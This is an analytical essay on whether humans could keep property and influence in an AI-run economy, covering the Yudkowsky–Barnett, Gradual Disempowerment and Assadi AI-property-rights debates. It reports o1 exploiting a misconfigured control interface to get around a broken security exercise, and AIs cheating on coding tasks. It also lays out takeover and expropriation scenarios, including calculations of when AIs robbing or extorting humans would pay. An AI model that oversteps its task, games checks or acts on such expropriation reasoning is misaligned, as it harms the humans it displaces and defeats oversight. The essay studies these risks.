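Suppose the machines surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. They would have to leave a hole for sunlight to reach Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. The hole's share of all sunlight is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

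πr² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH and then had about $170 billion, was $77.18. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can easily afford it, since he would also have to want to. If he gave $77 to every purpose anyone could think of, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion of them.

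Yudkowsky compared the hope that humans could pay for their sunlight to the hope of getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault can buy a cookie for less elsewhere, so he wouldn't pay $77 even if he wanted one. Humans could outbid AIs for sunlight only if they could use it to make something that AIs valued more than whatever the AIs could make with the same light. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that humans could do this, or that AIs would gain more by trading with them than by taking the light.

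A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is a smaller share of the Sun's output than a twentieth of a cent is of Arnault's fortune, although growing food would take more. An AI that wanted people alive could spare the energy even in a much smaller solar system. Yudkowsky concluded that the argument he was attacking depends almost entirely on what the AI wants and very little on the size of the solar system.

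Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely that the AIs would settle for a few gigawatts and leave most of the sunlight unused, because companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more profitable one, and because training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent. His example of persistence was o1, a model that OpenAI had tested on a computer security exercise. The machine that o1 had to break into failed to start, so o1 searched the network and found a misconfigured control interface. It used the interface to start a new copy of the machine with a command that printed the secret text o1 was supposed to find.

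This is good evidence of persistence within a task, but weak evidence about whether an AI would want unlimited resources. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, described HexHex, a program trained to maximise its chance of winning the board game Hex. Once it is sure to win, it doesn't try to win quickly, and when its makers penalised slow wins, its play either stayed the same or got worse.

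HexHex has a goal that it can fully achieve, but Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to have many goals, including at least one that it could always pursue a little further with more energy. That goal alone would give the AI a use for the last of the sunlight. He also argued that an AI content with a modest result might still build a more ambitious AI to achieve that result.

Readers objected to the choice of Arnault, who has given roughly $100 million to charity. One proposed a different comparison, in which you own a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over by force and expands it until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask to keep the $77 a year as a pension. The reader expected the real Arnault to agree. He might do so out of sympathy, which an unaligned AI might not have. But the revised example is closer to the actual situation in one way, because humans already have the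 sunlight they would be asking to keep.

### The odds that each side assumes

Yudkowsky's essay is about whether AIs would give humans something, while Barnett was asking whether they would steal from humans. Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers, even though he probably wouldn't give them that much. In Barnett's scenario, humans already own the Earth, and an AI that wants their sunlight has to consider what it might lose by taking it.

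Yudkowsky's fraction supports Barnett's argument. An AI that controlled the rest of the Sun's output would gain one part in 2.2 billion by taking Earth's share. If the theft put all its wealth at risk, the AI would do better to leave Earth alone unless the chance of losing was below one in 2.2 billion. But this argument requires somebody who can impose that loss. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear, and AIs that had agreed to divide Earth's sunlight would have no reason to punish each other for taking it. The gain is also this small only for AIs that already own nearly everything else. While humans still own most of the economy, AIs would gain far more from a successful attack and might accept a large risk for it.

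To support his claim that war is wasteful, Barnett cited a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon argued that rational opponents fight because bargaining fails, since both would do better to agree in advance to the war's probable outcome and avoid the cost of fighting. Suppose AIs would win everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, and would lose a share c of the total in the fighting. An attack is then worth p − c to them. They will accept any deal that gives them at least this much, so humans can keep at most 1 − p + c.

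| Chance that an attack succeeds | Cost of fighting to the AIs | Most that humans can keep | Human wealth if the economy has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 60 times the original |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 15 times the original |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | one fifth of the original |

The last column assumes that humans owned everything before AIs arrived and that they get the best deal available. Barnett had in mind cases like the first two rows, and Yudkowsky had in mind one beyond the third. Both could be right about how rational agents bargain, since the same formula gives both results.

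The critic who proposed the pandemic example had noticed that such a deal amounts to extortion. AIs that got half of what humans owned by threatening them could later demand more. As the AIs grew stronger, the deal would get worse for humans, until the AIs offered them a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answered that humans would still be better off than if nobody had built AIs, because AIs would create so much wealth. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this claim, which holds in the first two rows and fails in the third. With 100-fold growth, humans come out ahead only if they keep more than 1% of the total.

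A defender of trade in the LessWrong discussion pointed to countries with tiny armies or none, which their neighbours mostly leave alone. Another commenter replied that wars were common for most of recorded history, and suggested that peace is profitable today because skilled labour is expensive and raw materials are cheap. An invader cannot easily seize a population's skills. If AIs made labour almost free, the scarce resources would be land and energy, which an invader can seize. This weakens the historical evidence for Barnett's view under the conditions he predicted.

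Defenders of Yudkowsky's essay took from his other writing the premise that an attack would almost certainly succeed, which the essay itself does not argue for. He has often described an AI that designs microscopic machines, builds them within days or weeks, and kills everyone before anybody can respond. In that scenario p is almost 1 and c is almost 0. The defender of trade doubted that killing humans would ever cost nothing, and complained that the essay left out the assumptions its conclusion depended on. That complaint is reasonable if the essay is meant to show that AIs will not trade with humans, but less so given its stated aim of refuting the claim that a large solar system makes humans safe.

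Barnett had said earlier in 2024 that he would find the pessimists' case more convincing if they showed either that one AI would capture essentially all power while humans still controlled the world, or that AIs without such an advantage would try to take over despite having rivals. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the first scenario in 2008, and the gradual progress since then counts somewhat against it.

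A LessWrong commenter argued for something close to the second. If AIs get rich peacefully under existing law, they will eventually produce everything, while humans produce nothing but still receive an income. Every AI could then have more if the AIs jointly stopped paying that income. They would only have to agree on how to do this without endangering each other's property, which the commenter thought superintelligent machines would find fairly easy. Slow progress among many rivals makes a successful surprise attack less likely, but it also gives the AIs more time to reach such an agreement.

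## Whether ownership would protect humans who no longer work, 2024 to 2026

The dispute over trade with AIs had mostly been about attacks, threats and bargains. From late 2024, several writers considered a future without attacks, in which AIs take over nearly all work while humans keep their votes and live on income from their shares, houses and land. This could go badly even if nobody broke the law. Humans might own a smaller and smaller part of the economy, or governments might lose interest in protecting them, and each change could speed up the other.

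### Why a government might stop caring

In December 2024, L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, predicted that capital would matter more than ever once AI could replace human workers. Today, a rich person who wants something done has to find talented people, judge them correctly and persuade them to care about the job. Once AIs are as talented as these people, anyone with enough computer chips could run thousands of copies of the best one. He expected whoever was rich at that point to stay ahead permanently, because nobody could catch up by working harder or founding a better company.

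He was less worried about poverty. He estimated that if American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, the gift would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth once that wealth had doubled 16 times. At one doubling every three months, this would take four years.

L Rudolf L worried mainly about governments. He argued that feudal lords did well by extracting rent from illiterate peasants, but an industrial state is stronger if its people are educated, free to invent things and rich enough to buy them. A state whose offices, factories and armies run on AI gains no power from good schools, and a general strike does it little harm, so it will treat people well only if it chooses to. He thought democracy was the best safeguard, but only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. He also feared that states that spent little on humans would outcompete those that spent a lot.

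His forecast treats ownership as durable, so it is compatible with much of the law-abiding AI economy view. But the owners depend on a government that has fewer and fewer reasons to protect them. This argument has a gap, because a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would still have to please their owners. If those owners were human, some humans would keep their influence, though only a small minority, since most people own few shares or none.

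In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander gave several reasons to doubt that society would split permanently into the rich and everyone else. Voters may tolerate billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but they might feel differently about immortal, unemployed ones. He thought it fairly likely that governments would tax wealth heavily enough to even it out. Large gaps might also open among people who started with nothing. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half the first payment would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who had spent it all would have just the next $50,000. Both would still have far less than someone who had started with a billion.

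Alexander's tax depends on voters keeping control of the state, and L Rudolf L doubted that they would. Alexander partly accepted this objection, but his first priority would be to push AI companies back towards capping investors' returns and assigning all further profits to a nonprofit. OpenAI had adopted this arrangement but seemed about to drop the cap. Alexander's last suggestion was to make sure the government stays democratic, for instance by having the White House ask companies to instruct their AIs to obey the US government over the company when the two conflict.

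### How an economy and a state could drift away from humans together

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into a general theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, capable and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever done without it.

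In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms grow coffee because people earn wages they can spend on it. If AIs do the work, the wages stop, and what people want has less influence on what the economy produces. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AIs decide faster. Employers also pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules for human staff but not for AIs. People who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, so they become less employable even before the AI is ready.

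Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results, both of which could come about through lawful sales. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich or get richer, but they own a smaller share of the economy and have less say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is thriving. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making what humans need because humans had become too small a market.

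The state depends on people in three ways that AI could end:

- It needs their taxes. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, can already buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else.
- It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and whose own families would suffer under a hated government. Machines would remove that check, and better surveillance would let the state stop protests before they started.
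- It needs officials and judges to apply the law, and they use their own judgment when they do. If AIs drafted and interpreted the law, people might not be able to follow it without an AI's help.

The risk to the legal system is especially serious for people who live on income from what they own. A title deed could stay valid while the rules on inheritance, land use or property tax changed faster than any human owner could understand or contest them.

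Firms that profit from replacing people would also have more money to lobby governments for rules that let them replace more, as tobacco companies lobbied for decades against the public interest. Governments that compete for military and economic power would in turn change the economy, because they want their own firms to automate quickly.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a seemingly obvious remedy, taxing AI and giving humans the proceeds, moves the problem from the economy to the state. The government would provide most of its citizens' income instead of relying on them for most of its revenue, which would shift power from the citizens to the government.

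Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AIs' ownership of assets. Salib and Goldstein propose nearly the opposite, which is to give AIs property so that they have something to lose. The two proposals address different dangers. Property might make an AI less likely to attack, but whatever AIs own adds to the part of the economy that humans don't control. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI ownership to be mainly a stopgap, because countries that adopted them might fall behind countries that didn't.

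The speed of this change matters as much as its mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI advances without interruption while human influence declines. A long decline would give people time to notice and react. One sceptic argued that politicians would see obviously bad consequences and change the system. A critic replied that decades of scientific reports on climate change have not led to enough action.

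That comparison is only partly convincing. Much of the harm from climate change falls on other countries or later generations, whereas people notice at once when they lose a job. But a government could respond to the job losses with generous payments and still become less dependent on its citizens. Voters might feel that the problem had been solved while they were losing influence over the government.

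### Barnett's comparison with individuals today

Matthew Barnett replied in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that AIs and humans could trade peacefully even if their aims differed. Another participant asked what humans could sell if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that humans could live off their property by selling or renting out land and businesses, much as retired people live on savings, investments and public benefits.

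The participant also asked what "lawfully" could mean once humans were too weak to enforce any law. Barnett replied that every individual is already too weak to enforce the law alone. The rest of society could easily kill any one of us and take everything we own, yet few people fear this, because the law protects them. He thought the law could protect humans from AIs in the same way, even if AIs together were far more powerful.

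One response was that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. This comparison leaves out that humans, unlike these animals, have written laws, which AIs can read and will start out under. But this advantage protects humans only until somebody changes the laws.

Barnett's comparison has a weakness of its own. The rest of society has no common interest in robbing one person, and each of its members needs the same protection. Law has a much worse record of protecting weak groups whose land a stronger group wants. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the law, and in 1838 the federal government expelled most of the Cherokee.

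Retired people are better evidence for Barnett, since they keep their pensions even though they could not defend them by force. However, they vote, and the workers around them expect to grow old too, a point that also applies to Hanson's comparison to retirement.

Another participant asked whether Barnett was assuming that humans would earn at least as much on their capital as AIs did, an assumption Bostrom had doubted in 2014.

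### Whether humans could keep their share

Beren Millidge had already answered that question in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Barnett used Britain's landed aristocrats as an example of a class that declined in comfort. Millidge asked why they declined at all, since they had entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics.

His explanation is that the most important kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and many industrialists started with a small loan, bought one mill and kept reinvesting the profits. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of every new business, but new businesses are hard to buy into. Even today no fund holds every start-up, and the fastest-growing ones often need so little outside money that the founders keep most of the shares.

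Landlords also lacked information about factories. They could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of his surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory would earn, so they had to leave much of the gain to its owner. Millidge expects human investors to know just as little about AI businesses, so some of the gains would go to the AIs running them. Even where humans still legally owned a company, managers who knew far more than the shareholders would control it.

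Even small losses of ownership compound over many rounds of investment. If the original owners start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their share in each round, they own half of it after 69 rounds and 1.4% after about 425. Millidge thinks new entrants have historically taken much more than 1%. If the original owners lost half their share each time, they would have 1.6% after six rounds.

This argument holds only if AIs can keep the surplus that leaks to them. If the law treats every AI as company property, the surplus belongs to the shareholders, however little they understand about where it came from. Millidge assumes independent AIs with their own money, and he recommends preventing such AIs from existing. Defenders of AI property rights want AIs to be able to own wealth, which would create the conditions for the leak he describes.

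Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how well aristocrats had kept their wealth. One said that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average, which would make the example count against Millidge's argument. Others replied that people remember the families that survived and forget the French royals or the Qing dynasty. One of them also cited an estimate that nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century, whereas few people could now be living on rents from inherited estates. A reader asked for a breakdown of what happened to typical aristocrats, which would be better evidence than either side's examples.

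Another reader thought that Millidge's argument would fail if people learned to align AIs. If aristocrats had owned 60% of the capital, and 60% of industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would have kept their 60%. Humans with loyal AI managers would also keep their share, because the managers would know as much as any rival. This is a good answer to Millidge, but it relies on making AIs share humans' aims, and the law-abiding AI economy view is supposed to protect humans when that has failed.

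### A smaller share of a larger total

A simple example illustrates the disagreement. Humans start out owning everything, but their wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 30%.

| Years | Human wealth | Total wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 12% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 190 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 4.3 | 2,620 | 0.16% |

After 20 years humans are 2.7 times as rich as they were, but they own only about 1.4% of the total. If humans start with 100 units of wealth, the economy adds 30 in the first year and they keep only 5. AIs might have captured the other 25 because they are better at investing. But humans could also have earned the full 30 and spent 25 on goods and services that AIs sell, in which case their share would have fallen because they were living extremely well.

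Barnett would emphasise the 2.7 figure, because in his view people are better off and are not harmed by others becoming richer still. Humans' small share also makes them cheap to support, since a one-time tax of 1.4% on everyone else's wealth would roughly double what humans own. It also makes them less tempting to rob, because taking all human property would make the other owners only 1.4% richer in year 20, compared with about 50% in year five.

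Millidge accepts that most people may live better than they do today even as their share approaches zero. But they would lose control over the future, and he thinks that is reason enough to prevent this outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that humans could keep savings that had grown 2.7 times. With 1.4% of all wealth, humans would pay 1.4% of a flat wealth tax, so a government would lose little revenue without them. If every owner spent the same fraction of their wealth on lobbying, the others would outspend humans by about 70 to 1. Human savings might also buy less. If land and energy prices rose as fast as the whole economy, as rents did in the calculation about Hanson's human investors, the savings would buy only 1.4% as much land or energy as before. People who had kept their land would avoid this loss, but their wealth would then have grown much faster than 5% a year.

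The two sides disagree about whether a group with 1.4% of the wealth could keep the laws that protect it. The table does not show which side is right, and both can accept every number in it. The table also combines all human wealth, which could grow 2.7 times even if most of the gain went to a few thousand people.

### If a few humans own everything

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, considers a future in which humans keep all the capital but most people have very little of it. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it.

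They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When rich people save more, the number of tools grows faster than the number of workers to use them. An extra hammer is of little use to a worker who already has one, so the return on hammers falls and wages rise. That has limited how far the rich could pull ahead by saving. Robots that can use the hammers remove this limit, because extra capital then stays useful and nearly all income goes to the people who own it.

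Incomes would then be at least as unequal as wealth is now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Property, usually a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. A cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an economy of data centres and robot factories, so its owner could keep it securely and still have no income.

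The gap would also widen, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. Most people cannot buy shares in private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If ordinary savers earned 5% a year and the richest investors earned 30%, the arithmetic in the table would apply between humans too.

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep global tax on capital, but they expect it to be difficult because capital can move between countries. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can leave her existing investments in place and put all her profits into the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years at a return of 5% a year, or after about seven months at 100% a year. A country that attracted most of the world's capital could soon be too rich and well armed for the others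 to punish.

They are more hopeful than L Rudolf L that voters could keep control without being needed as workers. They argue that people can also have power through their ability to destroy things, and that advanced AI may spread that ability, for instance by making viruses easier to engineer. They hope people could have enough of it to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. This is a weak basis for democracy. A government that knew its citizens could do so much damage would have a strong reason to watch and disarm them, and the AIs described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would make that easier.

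The essay explores what follows if Piketty's model holds in an automated economy. Because it assumes that owners keep what they own, it cannot show that they would, and neither could Hanson's growth model. In a reply, *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or even absurd.

One such assumption is that all the savers are human. In their essay, Trammell and Patel conclude that the future will belong to whoever starts out rich, saves almost everything and invests patiently. In a 2026 interview, Trammell, the economist Alex Imas and Patel discussed what would happen if some humans or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. An AI with that aim and the right to own property would not need to spend money on a house, holidays or retirement. By the essay's reasoning, its wealth would eventually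 exceed that of every human investor who spent anything on living.

### Whether anyone would still recognise the owners

In 2026 a critic mocked the idea that shares in OpenAI would one day buy moons and galaxies. The critic argued that property titles are database entries that hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish, for example, had the weapons to take the Aztecs' gold. The critic added that even an AI that cared about humans would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge. The critic expected unaligned AIs to make property rules that left humans out, but others soon disputed this claim.

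Alexander agreed that nobody would get anything if AI were badly misaligned. But he thought money could well survive if companies succeeded at the alignment they were already attempting, which was to train an AI to follow a specification, a document that sets out how it should behave. He expected companies to keep writing specifications much like the instructions one would give a good remote worker: serve the customers, don't break national law, and defer to a corporate board in certain cases. Such AIs would advise the existing governments and companies. He thought money would survive partly because the people in charge were rich, and partly because nobody would have time to replace it.

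Others doubted that training on such a document would be enough. AIs still cheated on programming tasks even though their makers had told them not to. The specifications were written for chatbots that answer requests, and gave little guidance on how a vastly more powerful system should act on its own. Alexander answered that no method yet works reliably in every situation, and that if humans survive, somebody will have found one that does. He saw no reason to think this method was less likely than any other to become that reliable.

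They also argued about who would control the specification. Alexander thought a chief executive who wanted to seize power would have to replace his safety staff with loyal and very competent people, retrain the company's models over several months and hope that nobody reported him. He would also need a large lead over every rival. A reader replied that a whole company might agree to favour itself over everyone else, so no one would have to conspire against colleagues. The reader's scenario is more plausible, because employees who own shares would benefit from it.

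Alexander's answer is closer to Law-Following AI than to Barnett's view, because it relies on training rather than self-interest. If the training failed, Alexander would no longer have this reason to expect money to survive.

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit extended the criticism to economics in general. He argued that economists often change a few numbers in models of human societies without changing their structure. They treat property as secure, although it depends on who governs and who has the means of force. They count only humans as consumers, although an AI with its own money and goals would also spend. And they take people's wants as given, although AIs might be able to change what adults want as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants.

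The comparison with children raises a problem for the rentier argument. A child can own a fortune, but the law usually puts an adult in charge of it because children are easy to cheat. Kulveit thought humans might need similar protection from AIs. If so, guardians would make the decisions that ownership was supposed to leave to humans.

To show how much such assumptions matter, he supposed that a conclusion depends on ten of them, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6%. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that the assumptions behind *Capital in the 22nd Century* are right at around one in a hundred. The same arithmetic lowers the probability of any argument that depends on many claims. *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on six core claims, and if each had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be less than 5%.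 Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the assumptions are independent and the conclusion fails when any one of them is wrong.

One reader asked Kulveit for a published conclusion that would change if AIs were consumers, and suggested that forecasts of explosive growth and of a shrinking share of income for workers would not. The reader seems right about both, but conclusions about human living standards are more likely to change, because an economy can grow by 30% a year while AIs spend most of the increase on things no human wants.

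## Assadi's argument that AIs would protect human property to protect their own, 2026

In *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited on 3 January 2026, Guive Assadi tried to explain why property would be secure in an automated economy. He argued that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone, because attacking it would put theirs at risk. He also claimed that companies would work harder to align their AIs if the AIs could demand wages. In February 2026, Jan Kulveit complained that economists treat property as secure when they model an automated economy.

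Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, so he has a similar interest in automation. But his proposal would cost Mechanize's customers money, because AI laboratories would no longer own everything their AIs earned. He defended it in a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (episode 48).

Assadi would give future AIs the right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own, but only if they pursue steady goals across many situations. He used Claude 4.5 Opus, an Anthropic model, as an example of an AI that would not qualify. Humans would no longer own the AIs that had these rights, but they would keep their land and their shares, including shares in the companies that make AIs and chips. Eventually AIs would do nearly all the work, and humans would live on what these holdings earned.

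### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi puts the total wealth of Alaska, excluding federal property, at about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each of the other 340 million or so Americans. He asks why the other 49 states don't take it. It would be illegal, but 49 states could change the Constitution, and Alaskans could not win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but Assadi thinks the main reason they don't take the property is that everyone else would realise they might be next. People who expect to be robbed also stop working and investing. A restaurant owner, for example, has little reason to clean the floor if she might soon lose the restaurant. Even people who keep their property then find less to buy with it.

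Assadi's evidence that the damage would be severe comes from War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. Trotsky later recalled that Lenin had expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within six months. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin then gave up the policy. Assadi argues that every complex economy that has worked since, including those of Norway and modern China, has had secure property.

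Some of the collapse was due to the First World War and the civil war, and Assadi's figures do not separate these causes. A larger problem is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who did the work. Their failure is strong evidence that an economy collapses when farmers and factory owners cannot keep what they produce, but weak evidence about robbing people who produce nothing. Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison, because the landlords lived off their property, as humans would in Assadi's future. The government bought most of the country's rented farmland from them, at prices that inflation had made almost worthless, and sold it to the tenants. The economy then grew quickly for two decades.

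Filan had a similar doubt about Alaska. Alaskans work, own guns and are otherwise much like other Americans, so Filan could easily imagine himself in their place. He thought none of this would apply to humans who produced nothing and lived among much cleverer AIs. Assadi answered that weak groups often do a lot of damage before they lose, as insurgents have, and that humans might destroy things AIs wanted. But he did not rely on this answer, because his main argument is about what AIs would fear from each other.

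### Property as a focal point

Assadi treats property as a focal point and denies that respect for it comes from an innate human value. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described hunter-gatherers who ridicule, shun and sometimes kill a successful hunter who refuses to hand over his kill to the group. People accepted strong property rights only later, when they lived in large societies that needed them. If Assadi is right, AIs without any human values could come to respect property for the same reason.

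Boehm's evidence also has a less convenient implication. Hunter-gatherers have a stable rule that takes from the most productive people, and it suits them because hunting depends so much on luck. A group can therefore settle on rules very different from modern property law, and AIs might do so too. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if changing to another focal point would cost AIs more than they gained. He considers three alternatives:

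- A single superintelligence owns everything.
- Only AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating with each other can own property.
- Only AIs can own property, simply because they are AIs.

The incentive Assadi describes would not restrain a single superintelligence, so he has to show that one is unlikely to arise. Using Davidson and Eth's model of a software intelligence explosion, he guesses from past data an about even chance that AI research has recently been productive enough for progress to accelerate. But researchers were also getting more chips and data during that time. In a software explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed, and AIs would have to produce their own data. An AI can discover new facts about chess without observing the outside world, but not new facts about geography. For these reasons, Assadi puts the chance of an explosion at only 5% to 10%.

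That estimate is a personal judgement. Assadi explains why the chance should be lower than 50% but does not calculate how much lower. He separately told Filan that the risk of extinction or human slavery would be about 5% to 10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. A large part of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a closely coordinated group of AIs, rapidly overtaking the rest of the world economy. He liked a proposal to counter that danger by imposing punitive damages on companies that came close to causing an intelligence explosion.

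Without an explosion, Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, because their skills are uneven. A person who excels in programming contests can usually do a junior developer's job. In January 2026 the best AIs beat almost all professional programmers at contest problems but still could not fully replace a junior developer. Assadi thinks AIs and humans will have to work together while such gaps last, and that AIs will come to depend on human contracts and property law. Once human labour is worthless, he argues, AIs will be "stuck with" a system that descends from human society.

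That dependence would arise only if legislators gave AIs rights while the AIs still needed human help, and if AIs built up savings before that help stopped mattering.

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not so well that they could trust each other without property rights. Each would have secrets it did not want to reveal, and none could guarantee how it would behave later. Reading each other's neural networks would not solve this, because such networks are hard to interpret even for the AIs that run on them. If AIs still had to judge each other by past behaviour, an AI that had robbed humans would look like a dangerous partner.

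Critics have mostly focused on a system in which only AIs own property, which *on owning galaxies* describes. Assadi replies that mixed groups of humans and AIs are just as likely as a coalition of all AIs, unless humans unite the AIs against them by denying AIs rights.

### What AIs would gain and risk by robbing humans

Assadi gives no figures for how much AIs would gain by robbing humans or how large a risk would deter them. A simple illustration shows what his argument requires. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and AIs own the other 99%. If the AIs take the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every AI becomes about 1% richer. Let p be the increase in an AI's chance of later losing everything because the robbery has made property less secure. An AI that wants to maximise its expected wealth will join in only if

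(1 − p) × 100 ÷ 99 > 1, so p < 1%

In other words, robbery pays only if it raises each AI's own chance of ruin by less than about one percentage point.

The added risk needed to deter AIs from robbing humans equals the human share of all wealth. It is ten percentage points if humans own 10%, but only a tenth of a point if they own 0.1%, provided the robbery of a small group still alarms other owners. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest what they earn.

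Robbery could also make AIs feel less secure and so invest less. If output stayed 1% lower as a result, the gain from robbery would disappear. Assadi reports a fall 80 times as large for Russian industry. An even smaller loss would deter AIs that disliked risk.

Early on, robbery would be far harder to deter. If humans own 90% of all wealth, AIs could become ten times as rich by taking it, and only an added risk of more than 90 percentage points would outweigh that gain. An online critic of AI rights compared humans to a king who owns $1 trillion in gold, guarded by three men with batons, in a country of a billion very poor people. The people, who each own some rags and perhaps a mud hut, could divide the gold and get $1,000 apiece, and fear for their own property would hardly stop them.

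A supporter of AI rights replied that humans are already in the king's position, since AIs today own nothing. That is a good reason to think property would make AIs somewhat less likely to rebel, but it does not show that a small amount would be enough. Until AIs became rich, humans would have to rely on something else, such as AIs being too weak to rebel or not wanting to.

The calculation also assumes that AIs act together when they rob humans. Suppose instead that a single AI with 0.1% of all wealth steals a tenth of what humans own. It doubles its wealth, while every owner in the economy shares the loss of confidence. The thief therefore has little reason to hold back, although other AIs have a reason to stop it because they fear being next. Human property would depend on those AIs acting as police, much as it now depends on courts and police officers.

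Filan worried that a single theft could start a chain reaction. Even if taking human property were irrational for every AI, each might still have something like a 0.5% chance of doing it. After the first theft, the others would have less reason to hold back, because the norm would already be broken. If 100 AIs acted independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would steal. Bryan Caplan had used the same odds for generations of emulations.

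Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the United States would have had a hard time policing Andrew Jackson, who was president. AIs could probably punish a minor thief but would find it much harder to punish the strongest AI.

### Who would fear being next

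The argument works only if AIs believe that robbing humans would put their own property at risk, and Filan doubted that they would. He and Assadi imagined three types of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. All three do useful work, while humans are weaker still and do none. Filan thought AIs could cut out those who contributed nothing, and that type A would have no reason to worry because everyone would still want its work.

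Assadi replied that better AIs would probably make the A type useless one day, while it still owned what it had saved. It would then be in the same position as the humans. A rule that anyone who stops working loses their property is a threat to all who expect to stop. He noted that such a rule resembled a principle from War Communism, "He who does not work, neither shall he eat."

Barnett had also argued in 2024 that AIs would fear becoming obsolete. A weakness of his version was that an AI could arrange for its successor to share its goals. How much the fear matters depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible needs others to respect its collection after it has stopped working. Salib and Goldstein's imaginary AI, which wants only to discover prime numbers, could spend its last dollar on computing the day before it became obsolete, and nobody could take its discoveries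 away.

The table shows how likely AIs must be to become obsolete for the argument to hold. It assumes that humans own 1% of all wealth and that an AI loses its property only if it becomes obsolete and somebody then robs it.

| Chance that an AI will become obsolete while it still has savings | How much a robbery of humans must raise the risk to obsolete AIs to make the robbery a bad bet |
|---|---|
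| 100% | more than 1 percentage point |
| 50% | more than 2 points |
| 10% | more than 10 points |
| 2% | more than 50 points |
| Below 1% | no increase is large enough |

An AI sure to become obsolete should be very reluctant to set a bad example, but one that thinks its chance of becoming obsolete is only 2% should join the robbery unless it expects the example to make a great difference. Assadi's answer to Filan is therefore strong as long as AI keeps improving quickly and old models cannot keep up with new ones.

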